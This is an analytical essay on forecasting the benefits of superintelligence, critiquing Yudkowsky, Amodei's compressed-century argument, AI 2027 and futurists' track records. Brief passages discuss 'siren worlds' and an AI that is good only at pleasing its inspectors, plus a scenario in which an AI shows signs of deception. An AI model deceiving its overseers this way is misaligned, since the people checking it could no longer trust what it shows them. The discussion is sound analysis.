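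In his 2004 essay on coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky wrote that something about the future after superintelligence is guaranteed to horrify people today, "because things will get better".

Yudkowsky supports this by imagining how Americans in 1800 would react to the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to that. Other people would be appalled that the federal government had forced abolition on every state. The dancers on MTV would also shock everyone. He suggests that future shocks might include humanity abandoning private property or moving everyone's mind into a computer whether they like it or not.

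In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. He thinks Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. A companion post, *Building Weirdtopia*, turns this idea into a writing exercise. Because utopias and dystopias both confirm their author's existing moral views, the writer has to invent a third world that violates those views but is arguably better than the utopia. In one example, people keep science secret so that everyone can have the pleasure of discovering it. They hold fearsome initiation rituals, and someone who knows only basic science may have done revolutionary work in it. Yudkowsky cautions that not every moral view people hold is wrong.

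A very good future seems likely to contain something that would shock people today, since it would be surprising if they were the first to have no serious moral blind spots. Yudkowsky suggests that later generations might regard keeping chimpanzees in cages, or even sending children to school, much as people now regard slavery. But "guaranteed" is too strong. The evidence is mostly one stretch of history, and people in 1800 had no benevolent superintelligence to take their feelings into account. An AI could also choose a slightly worse future that shocked nobody.

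If most good futures would horrify people today, then horror is weak evidence that a future is bad. Suppose 90% of good futures and 99% of bad ones contain something horrifying, and someone thinks a particular future is equally likely to be good or bad. Learning that it contains something horrifying should lower their probability that it is good only from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%.

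It matters a lot what the horrifying thing is. If 1% of good futures and 50% of bad ones contain millions of people in constant agony, seeing that should lower the probability that the future is good from 50% to about 2%. Seeing unfamiliar kinds of marriage should lower it much less.

People also disagree about whether they should change their minds when a future both shocks and attracts them. A commenter on *Eutopia is Scary* argues that if an imagined world violates your principles but still appeals to you, you should treat the appeal as evidence against them. That seems reasonable if the appeal survives reflection, though people can also find bad things attractive. Another commenter describes a harsh brotherhood that owns its members and constantly punishes them, and says it is scary how appealing the fantasy is.

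Horror could also be an accurate response to a real loss. In *Utopian hope versus reality*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant imagines a man from the past who learns that people now have good clothes, long lives and cheap travel. The participant doubts that the man would approve of any change in culture or norms. The man might see modern people, almost none of whom would share his values, roughly as they would see contented machines that cared only about making paperclips.

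Someone who objects to interracial marriage because of false beliefs about race might drop the objection after learning the facts. But someone can want his religion to survive without making any factual mistake. An AI that was benevolent towards him would have to count the religion's disappearance as a cost, even if everyone born later was happy without it.

### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky considered having the programmers appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to inspect the AI's predicted outcome before the AI acted. The Judge could let the AI go ahead or stop it but couldn't ask for changes, because editing the outcome would mean choosing humanity's future for it. A refusal would leave humanity no worse off than before.

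The case for a Judge is that the AI's procedure might work as designed and still harm people, because its designers misunderstood what they were designing. Yudkowsky accepted that his proposal could in theory do arbitrarily awful things. He also thought people shouldn't trust any part of such a system until they had seen it work better than they do.

The case against having a Judge is that it lets someone from the past veto the future. A broad-minded American of 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have stopped it, and slavery might have lasted longer. In a harder example from Yudkowsky, humanity's extrapolated wishes give every infant a private universe in which to develop into something other than a human adult. The Judge would see weeping parents and read sophisticated philosophical arguments for taking their children away. Yudkowsky didn't expect this to happen, but he admitted that he would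 get some questions of this kind wrong.

The Judge's usefulness would depend on its errors and on what happens after a refusal. Suppose that 90% of the outcomes an AI might propose are good, and that the Judge stops 95% of the bad ones but also 30% of the good ones. It would then approve a good outcome in 63% of cases and a bad one in 0.5%, so more than 99% of approved outcomes would be good. It would also stop a good outcome in 27% of cases.

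Stopping for a year of further checking might be worthwhile, even though hundreds of thousands of people would die of malaria in that time. The harm could be far greater if stopping means that a careless rival builds the next superintelligence. Yudkowsky's point that a refusal leaves humanity no worse off than before is true only if humanity could safely have stayed as it was.

### Futures selected for looking good

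If the Judge refused an outcome, the programmers might change the procedure and show the Judge a new one. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts. Choosing one of three equally likely options takes log₂ 3 bits of information, so the programmers would have only about 1.6 bits of influence over the future. He was extremely reluctant to let them go through sixteen options, which would give them 4 bits, because they would be looking for a future that suited them.

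Another reason to stop searching early comes from Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who in 2014 described what he called siren worlds. These are possible futures that are terrible but look wonderful to anyone inspecting them. A malicious AI could design one on purpose, but if any exist among the vast number of futures people could choose from, a powerful enough search for the one that looks best will also find them. Armstrong therefore recommended limited searches over unrestricted ones.

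A milder version of the problem arises even when nothing is deceptive. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the optimizer's curse in 2006. Let

A = T + E,

where A is how good a future looks, T is how good it really is, and E is an error. Suppose that T and E are independent, follow bell curves with an average of 0, and each have a standard deviation of 1. Their variances add up to 2, so A has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

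The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best-looking of 1,000 futures therefore appears to be about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6, standard deviations of true value above average. Half of the variance in apparent value (A) comes from true value (T), so on average half of that apparent advantage is real, and the future's expected true value is about 2.3 standard deviations above average.

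People who chose this future would be disappointed, but they would still have chosen well. A future picked at random would have an expected value of 0, and someone who could see the true values could expect to get about 3.2. Siren worlds make the search dangerous because they look far better than they are. Suppose that one future in 10,000 looks 10 standard deviations above average but is really 10 below.

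| Futures searched | Chance of including a siren world | Expected value of the best-looking future, without siren worlds | With siren worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2.7 | −5.3 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 3.1 | −10.0 |

The search through 100 futures gives the best result in the table. The figures are invented, and nobody knows how common siren worlds are, so the table can't be used to decide how many futures to search. It does show how searching through more futures can make the result worse when people judge them by appearances.

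A benevolent superintelligence wouldn't try to deceive anyone, and if it could judge the futures accurately, it could remove the siren worlds before people saw the list. The problem returns if people use their own impressions to check whether the AI is benevolent, because an AI that was good only at pleasing its inspectors would pass too.

People who know about the optimizer's curse can partly correct for it. If the errors have variance v and the true values have variance 1, a future that looks A above average has an expected true value of A / (1 + v) above average. When v is the same for every future, this correction shrinks all the estimates by the same factor and doesn't change which future ranks first. But people probably make larger errors about strange futures than about familiar ones. Suppose a familiar future looks 2 above average and v is 0.25, while a strange one looks 3 above average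 and v is 3. Their expected values are 2 / 1.25 = 1.6 and 3 / 4 = 0.75, so the familiar future is the better choice even though it looks worse. A promise to end malaria would need little correction, since people know fairly well what the disease does and what life is like without it.

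## Forecasting benefits from the limits on intelligence

We can predict some of what would slow a superintelligence down even if we can't guess its methods. However intelligent it was, it would have to wait for cells to divide and for vaccine trials to follow children through a few rainy seasons, and we know roughly how long those things take. The most developed forecast of this kind is Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei used to work in biology and neuroscience and now runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models.

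Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" describes what the world might look like "if everything goes right", so it mixes a conditional forecast with a wish. Amodei says he doesn't know whether that world is realistic, but he explains how he arrived at his main numbers, so readers can check them.

### Powerful AI and the five limits

Amodei dates his forecasts from the arrival of "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments. It works alone on tasks that take days or weeks. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment. Its developers can run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can cooperate. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is close to what Vinge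 called weak superhumanity.

Amodei expects the effect of such a system to fall between transforming the world within days and adding very little. To work out where, he borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He defines the marginal returns to intelligence as how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon, and he lists five things that can keep them low.

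- The outside world has its own speed. Experiments on animals can take months, and experiments on people often take years. Many have to happen in sequence, because each builds on the last.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
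- Some systems, such as chaotic ones, are too complex to predict far ahead. If errors double every day, measurements that are a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only about ten days.
- People impose constraints, such as the rules for clinical trials, or simply refuse to change their habits.
- Physical laws don't bend. Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

How much people limit an AI depends on its aims. Amodei assumes that a well-meaning AI wouldn't break laws or harm people to achieve its goals, whereas a ruthless one could test drugs on prisoners. Benevolence therefore makes the AI slower and a little easier to forecast.

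Most of these limits can loosen over time. An AI might invent a laboratory test that replaces experiments on live animals, or help a government improve its clinical trial system. Amodei therefore expects these limits to hold AI back at first, but expects AI to find ways around many of them later.

### From the limits to a compressed century

His central claim is that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. His argument is roughly as follows.

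1. About one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, arguably drives more than half of all progress in biology. CRISPR, a method for editing genes, is one example.
2. More talent would speed up these discoveries a great deal, perhaps by ten times or more.
3. Many of them don't depend on each other, so researchers can pursue them in parallel.
4. Powerful AI supplies the talent, and it can run the whole research process as well as analyse data.
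5. It probably can't go 100 times faster, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.
6. Clinical trials are slow mostly because most new drugs barely work. Drugs that work very well get through much faster.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Amodei supports it by noting that the same few people often make several major discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. He also notes that biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool, and that many breakthroughs came from small projects that few people believed in.

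This is decent evidence that talent matters, but it doesn't show that ten times the talent would bring ten times the discoveries. Successful scientists also get more money and better students, which helps them succeed again. The CRISPR example is also less clear than it looks, because some of those 25 years went into collecting data, which is one of Amodei's own limits on intelligence. Researchers only worked out in the mid-2000s that the odd stretches of bacterial DNA matched viral DNA, and they needed a large stock of published gene sequences to see it.

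Amodei offers a practical way to turn the claim into specific predictions: ask what human biologists would achieve on their own in the next hundred years. This avoids having to predict a mind smarter than one's own, but it still faces Popper's problem that nobody can state future discoveries in advance. Amodei mostly deals with that by extending trends, though the trends don't always support his predictions. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, the rate in a hundred years would be 0.98^100, or about 13%, of today's. He suggests that reductions of 95% or more are possible, but at 2% a year, a 95% reduction would take about 148 years.

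Amodei's prediction that lifespans will double to about 150 years has a similar weakness. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century largely because fewer children died, a gain that can't be repeated. He acknowledges that slowing ageing is a different task, but he trusts the trend anyway. He also admits that it may not be possible to tell within ten years whether lifespans have doubled.

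### His claims and how sure he is

| Field | Main claims for the 5–10 years after powerful AI | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and health | Doctors can prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases; most cancer and genetic disease disappears; Alzheimer's becomes preventable; lifespans double | Highest, though he expects to be wrong about details |
| Neuroscience | Most mental illness becomes curable or preventable; everyday experience improves | High, for the same reasons; very uncertain about conditions like psychopathy, which may lie in the brain's structure |
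| Poverty | About half of the health benefits reach even the poorest countries; poor economies grow by 20% a year | Optimistic about health; "hopeful, though not confident" about growth |
| Peace and government | Democracies take the lead in AI; courts become fairer and public services better | Low; he sees no strong reason to think AI favours democracy |
| Work and meaning | People find meaning in relationships and hard projects; the economy eventually needs a new form | He says he lacks clear answers |

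His confidence falls when the results depend more on what people agree to do, as his method implies. He calls 20% growth a "dream scenario", but it would achieve somewhat less than he says. Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa is about $2,000 a year. Ten years of 20% growth would raise that to about $12,400 if the population stayed the same, a little below China's level today. But the region's population grows by about 2.5% a year, which would lower the figure to about $9,700.

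In his discussion of poverty, he thinks AI could probably improve the planning of malaria eradication campaigns and the delivery of supplies. A vaccine people need only once would also be much easier to distribute than drugs they need at every infection. He thinks it would be easier still to release mosquitoes carrying a bacterium that stops them from spreading disease, or to wipe the mosquitoes out with a gene drive, because this takes only one or a few central actions. The logistics would indeed be easier, but whose consent a gene drive would need is still an open question.

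### The part that doesn't speed up

Suppose that a project takes 100 months. AI does 90 months of the work 100 times faster, so that part takes 0.9 months, and the other 10 months stay as they were. The project now takes 10.9 months, which is about 9 times faster. Even if AI finished its part instantly, the project would still take 10 months, so it could never go more than 10 times faster. In general, if a share p of the work goes s times faster, the whole goes

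S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds it up only so far.

Fifty years of progress in five, or a hundred in ten, is a tenfold speed-up. If biology were one long chain of steps, the AI would have to speed up at least 90% of the chain, and if it sped up only 90%, it would have to do that part instantly.

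Amodei's answer is that biology isn't one chain. Thousands of projects can run side by side, so AI could increase the number that finish each year even if each one still takes a while. This is right, but the delay still matters over a period as short as ten years. Suppose that AI starts ten times as many successful projects a year and that each takes d years to reach patients. For the first d years, patients receive only the results of older projects, at the usual rate. After ten years they have received

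d + 10 × (10 − d)

years' worth of ordinary progress. Amodei thinks a drug that works very well could take about one year from start to finish, in which case the total is 91. Yet Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from 2026, puts the typical time for a drug to pass through the regulatory pipeline at 7 to 8 years. With a delay of 7.5 years, the total is only about 33.

So the forecast depends heavily on regulators. In the 2026 essay, Amodei worries that the number of new drugs will overwhelm the regulatory system. He wants agencies to decide now what they would need before accepting AI simulations in place of some tests, such as toxicity tests in several animal species.

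The first malaria vaccine, RTS,S, shows how much of a real project might stay slow. Scientists had created it by 1987. The large final trial ran from 2009 to 2014, and health workers began pilot vaccinations in three countries in 2019. WHO recommended the vaccine in 2021, and Cameroon became the first country to add it to routine vaccinations outside the pilots in 2024. The table compares that history with two invented alternatives.

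| Stage | Actual years | Early work 100 times faster | Every stage faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and early trials | 22 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Large trial | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Review and preparing the pilots | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Pilots | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Buying doses and preparing clinics | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 37 | 15.2 | 5.5 |

In the first alternative, AI makes only the early work 100 times faster, which makes the whole process 2.4 times faster. Even that estimate is generous, because the early work included trials on people. In the second, everyone hurries and skips the pilots, which makes the process 6.7 times faster, still short of ten.

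A more effective vaccine would make it easier to justify speeding up some parts of testing. RTS,S prevented only about a third of malaria cases over four years in young children who received four doses, so researchers needed about 15,000 children to measure its effects properly. The number of people a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a vaccine that prevented 90% of cases might need about a sixth as many children to show that it works. Researchers would still need a large group to detect rare side effects, and at least four years to find out whether protection lasts that long.

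People also get faster without help from AI. The second malaria vaccine, R21, went from the start of its large trial to WHO's recommendation in about two and a half years, compared with twelve for the first, RTS,S. R21's developers could build on RTS,S, and WHO had already reviewed one malaria vaccine.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorised it about eleven months later. A cleverer designer could have saved a few days at most. Amodei thinks regulators should have approved such vaccines in about two months, which would have required faster trials and a greater willingness to accept risk.

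### Why stop just above the best humans?

Amodei's country of geniuses stays only somewhat smarter than the best people throughout his ten-year forecast. Many readers have found this odd, because if people can build such a system, it can presumably help build a much smarter one. A far smarter AI might also loosen the limits themselves by building robots that run a thousand times as many experiments, producing far more energy to power its computers, or simulating the human body well enough to skip most clinical trials.

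Amodei replies in a footnote that he expects AI to build smarter AI, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine because other factors will limit the pace of progress by then. For example, if an experiment takes a year to run, even perfect planning won't shorten it.

The fixed-remainder formula helps show what they disagree about. If 10% of the work can't speed up, the maximum overall speedup is tenfold, and extra intelligence beyond a certain point adds almost nothing. If a smarter AI cuts that part to 1%, the maximum rises to a hundredfold. Amodei's reply works only for limits that intelligence can't remove, and he expects many limits to weaken. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, so he seems more certain about the minimum delay than about the total progress.

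His forecast is a reasonable rough minimum for what a superintelligence in the full sense could do if people cooperated. It is much weaker as an estimate of the maximum, because it assumes that nobody finds a good substitute for slow experiments. For malaria, that substitute might be a model of the immune system accurate enough to predict which vaccines protect children, though no one knows whether such a model is possible.

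In another footnote, Amodei adds that the pace he describes is probably close to the limit of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence. That gives a benevolent AI a reason to go slowly, but it doesn't limit what the AI could do.

### Institutions and physical work

Other critics think Amodei expects change too soon. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world over decades. They separate inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products. Laboratories can do the first quickly, but the other two can go only as fast as organisations change. Their main historical example is electricity. Factories got little from electric motors for decades, until owners rearranged the buildings and the work to suit the motors.

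Narayanan and Kapoor don't think people should picture AI as a superintelligence, so part of their argument doesn't apply to a question that assumes one, but their point about adoption still applies. A perfect malaria vaccine would still need refrigerators, roads, nurses and parents who trust it. Amodei agrees that institutions slow things down, but he thinks medicine is an exception because people generally use drugs once they exist. That is truer in rich countries. Most children who die of malaria live in places where existing drugs and nets don't reach everyone.

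Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, put a similar objection into mathematical form. Konrad Kording comes from AI research and Ioana Marinescu from economics. They divide the economy into physical work, which changes the world directly, and intelligence, which makes the physical work less wasteful. Total output is

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ),

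where P is physical output, I is the output of intelligence, and τ is the weight of the physical part. The number ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, they are complements, like a cook and a recipe, and output needs both.

Suppose τ is 0.5, P stays at 1 and ρ is −1. When I is also 1, output is 1. Ten times as much intelligence raises output to 1.82, and 100 times as much raises it to 1.98, but no amount raises it to 2. With these numbers, the equation matches the fixed-remainder formula with half of the work fixed. But if ρ is 0.5, so that intelligence can fairly easily replace physical work, 100 times as much intelligence raises output to about 30, and there is no ceiling.

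The disagreement is therefore largely about ρ. Kording and Marinescu assume it is negative because machines and workers were complements in studies of manufacturing. That is a sensible starting point, but nobody has measured ρ for a superintelligence that can design its own machines. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology could gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which would raise ρ.

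They also cite evidence that returns to intelligence diminish. At its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, information technology added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth. The number of researchers keeps rising while progress per researcher falls, including in medicine. In one study, among the top few per cent of earners, those with higher pay had slightly lower cognitive ability.

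The evidence on research matters most for Amodei's argument. If discoveries get harder to find once people have made the easy ones, ten times the effort brings less than ten times the progress. The evidence on earnings is weaker because high pay depends on many things besides solving hard problems, and because we can infer little about minds far outside the human range from small differences between clever people.

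### AlphaFold and the drugs that haven't arrived

Amodei cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a proof of principle. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and working one out in a laboratory could take months or years. Scientists had determined fewer than 200,000 shapes over about five decades. By 2022, DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million. AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

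Researchers at Oxford had struggled for years to get a clear picture of Pfs48/45, a protein that the malaria parasite needs to develop inside a mosquito. AlphaFold's prediction of the protein's structure helped them interpret blurry experimental data. A vaccine based on this protein could stop people from infecting mosquitoes, but it would still have to go through trials.

It is much harder to name an approved drug that exists because of AlphaFold, but this is weaker evidence against Amodei than it looks. DeepMind released the program in 2021, and a drug that entered the regulatory pipeline that year would typically leave it in 2028 or 2029. The fixed-remainder formula also predicts a modest effect. If finding a protein's shape takes one year of a twelve-year project, doing it instantly makes the whole project 9% faster.

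AlphaFold's success also depended on the protein shapes that laboratories had spent those five decades collecting, which DeepMind used to train it. Few other problems in biology have such a large, clean set of known answers. Amodei would reply, fairly, that AlphaFold is a narrow tool and that he is forecasting the effects of an AI that does nearly everything a biologist does. AlphaFold therefore supports his claim that AI can make one hard step much faster, but it isn't evidence of how fast biology as a whole would advance.

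### Large gains on single tasks, small gains at work

Office work is an easier test because it doesn't involve waiting for cells to grow. Kording and Marinescu cite studies of specific tasks and occupations in which generative AI raised productivity by 15% to 56%. Studies that cover all industries find much smaller effects. In Denmark, workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time. In American surveys from 2024, people who used generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their time, or an average of 1.4% across all workers, including nonusers.

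The fixed-remainder formula can reconcile these figures. If AI cuts the time for the tasks it helps with by a third, a total time saving of 5.4% means that it helps with about 16% of the work. Even if AI did that 16% instantly, the whole job would go only about 1.2 times as fast.

Even work with few physical delays offers little evidence that output will rise in line with intelligence, because somebody still has to decide what to do, talk to colleagues and wait for their answers.

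But the surveys measured AI that helped people with part of a job and was much weaker than the systems people use in late 2026. Amodei's forecast is about AI that could do the rest of the job too, so the small gain in the surveys doesn't rule out a large one later.

### Mathematics and the time it takes to check

Mathematics should suit the method even better, because mathematicians rarely need laboratories and don't need a regulator to approve their proofs. Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems.

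A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. A proof that passes is very unlikely to contain a logical error, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what its author intended and that the result is new and interesting. If a proof isn't written in such a language, experts have to check it by reading it.

If AI came to write proofs in large numbers, checking them could become the slow part. If an AI wrote 500 papers and an expert needed two weeks to check each one, checking them all would take one expert about 19 years, and few people may have the right expertise for any given result. More formal proofs would reduce that work, and Amodei expects limits to be worked around in ways like this.

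Biology has no equivalent of Lean, software that can confirm that a mathematical proof follows from its premises. Nobody can yet confirm that a vaccine works without giving it to people. So AI's success in mathematics is stronger evidence that it could devise a good plan against malaria than that the plan would produce results quickly.

### What Amodei wrote in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeated his definition of powerful AI but focused on its dangers. He wrote that powerful AI might be only one or two years away and asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027. He no longer assumed that the geniuses would have good intentions, and wrote that they might be obedient or have alien motives.

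In the same essay he criticised people who think catastrophe is inevitable for relying on abstract arguments and underestimating how often "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong. The criticism is sound, and it also applies to an argument that goes from a list of discoveries like CRISPR to a forecast of a century of medical progress in a decade.

By September, Amodei was calling for AI companies to slow down (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. But he repeated that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years".

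That gives a date of 2031 to 2036, the same range Amodei called an aggressive timeline in 2024. But the earlier forecast counted from the arrival of powerful AI, which he described in his 2026 policy essay as still a year or two away. Applied literally, the original method now gives about 2032 to 2038. A deliberate slowdown could push the date later, though perhaps by less than the length of the slowdown if drug trials and regulators are the main source of delay.

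In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts AI's great potential in such openings without arguing for it. This is fair about the 2026 essays, which give the benefits only a few lines, but the 2024 essay does argue for them, at least in biology.

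Some new evidence bears on his assumption that AI's help in building AI will have a limited effect. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to AI. The increase is large, but it doesn't show whether further doublings would follow or how much they would help outside AI research.

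Amodei also stands to gain if people believe his forecast. WPXI reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, the largest initial public offering on record. In 2024 he said he hadn't written more about AI's benefits partly because he risked sounding like a propagandist. His interest is a reason to rely more on the parts of his argument that outsiders can check, such as the length of drug trials, than on his guess that AI would make discoveries ten times faster, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Companies can also use forecasts like his as a reason to hurry, although Amodei now argues for a slower pace.

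### Two briefer attempts

OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, published a short essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, in June 2025. He wrote that the takeoff had already started. He expected systems that could produce novel insights to arrive in 2026, and robots that could do real-world tasks to arrive in 2027. He thought intelligence and energy would become abundant in the 2030s, and that people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

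Altman expects progress to accelerate because advances in AI and robotics help produce further advances. AI helps researchers build better AI, the money it earns pays for more computers, and robots could eventually build more robots and the factories that make them. He doesn't ask what would hold back progress in each field, so it's hard to get a prediction about malaria from his essay. This omission may matter less for manufacturing than for medicine, because robots that build robots would directly address the physical limits Amodei describes.

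Altman was also describing his own company's product, and OpenAI needs investors to pay for large amounts of computing power before the promised abundance arrives. The claims he attached dates to are the most useful part of the essay, because readers can check them against events.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, presents its forecast as a story with two endings. In the favourable ending, the leading American company slows down after finding signs that its AI is deceptive. It rebuilds the system so that people can read its reasoning, then develops a superintelligence that does what its overseers want. By about 2029 there are cures for many diseases, fusion power and an end to poverty, even in developing countries.

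The story was written one step at a time, with each step chosen as the most plausible continuation of the last. Separate estimates of computing power and the speed of AI research support the early steps, and people have already begun to grade the near-term predictions. The story covers the benefits only briefly, at the end. It mentions cures for diseases but doesn't describe who ran the trials or how the medicines reached patients. By Amodei's reasoning, a year or two would be very little time for all of that, although the story does include large numbers of robots that could do some of the physical work.

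The favourable ending of AI 2027 also needs a long series of events to go right, including a vote to slow down, a technical success and a deal with China. The cures at the end are therefore only as probable as the whole series, whereas Amodei's estimate of how long a trial takes doesn't depend on the vote. AI 2027 doesn't present the ending as a likely path or a recommendation, so this dependence isn't an error.

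Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, and his organisation, the AI Futures Project, is a nonprofit with no AI model to sell. But it depends on donors and public attention, and a vivid story about the near future attracts attention more easily than a table of trial lengths.

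## How well comparable forecasts have done

No superintelligence exists yet, so nobody can score a forecast about one. The closest substitutes are old forecasts about technology, the arrival of human-level AI and world politics. From these we can learn whether people who looked decades ahead did better than guesswork, and which mistakes they made. But the inventors, companies and governments in these forecasts were all human, so the results can't show how well anyone would predict an agent smarter than themselves.

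Old forecasts are also hard to grade. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has studied them, notes that many were too imprecise to judge true or false later. A grader often has to decide what the forecaster meant, and two careful graders can reach very different scores.

### Dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI dating back to 1950, of which 95 were about when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, and the years often differed by fifty or more. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert. Fifteen predictions whose dates had passed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had shown no advantage over anyone else.

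The comparison with non-experts rests on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data didn't include whether each forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column describing how each forecaster reached the prediction, in which "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. As a result, I. J. Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made an error. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54% of the predictions by researchers working on artificial general intelligence fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The groups seem to differ, but the samples are small and the figures don't show which group was more accurate.

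The forecasts still disagree widely after the correction. Most of these dates must be wrong, although AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that their overall spread could still be informative. The preference for dates about twenty years away looks suspicious because it lets forecasters sound relevant without being tested soon. It could also be innocent, since people who expect AI in two centuries have less reason to publish a date. Human-level AI hadn't arrived by 2012, so the study could find predictions that had failed but none that had yet come true.

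### Kurzweil's grades

Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009 and 2019 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports the marks he gave his own predictions for 2009. Armstrong organised volunteers to grade the predictions for both years. The programmer Dan Luu graded a different list, from Wikipedia, that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited as evidence of 86% accuracy.

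| Grader | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 for 2009 | 82% "entirely correct" and another 12% "essentially correct" |
| Volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | About as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false |
| Volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 12% of ratings "true", 52% "false" |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 for various years | 7% correct |

Some of the gap between Kurzweil and the others comes from how they read the text. They divided it into different numbers of predictions, and a sentence such as "people use X" could mean that everyone does or that somebody does. Kurzweil also had an obvious interest in reading his own predictions generously. Other predictions failed more clearly. The New Atlantis reports that Alex Knapp, who graded the 2009 predictions for Forbes, found most of them wrong, including a claim that prices would be falling in nearly every part of the economy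 because computers were getting cheaper.

The volunteers rated Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 as much less accurate than his predictions for 2009. This comparison is more informative than either score alone because both projects used similar scales, though mostly with different graders. It suggests that Kurzweil was much less accurate when predicting twenty years ahead than ten.

Kurzweil's record on lifespans bears directly on Amodei's forecast. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. According to Luu, the actual gain was about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil started with too high a figure and then assumed it would rise.

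### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) asked the research group Arb to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, a reputation that didn't depend on their predictions being right. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction and marked each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous/near miss. The table covers predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. The first three columns of figures exclude the ambiguous/near-miss predictions, and the last counts them as wrong.

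| Writer | All | Technology alone | Effects on economy or culture | All, strictest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 32% (12 of 37) | 35% (23 of 66) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 40% (44 of 110) | 40% (129 of 325) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 19% (5 of 26) | 28% (19 of 67) |

Karnofsky thinks these results are mediocre but far from hopeless. Luu, writing a few months later, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found much lower scores. Only three had made enough clear predictions for him to give a meaningful percentage. Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%.

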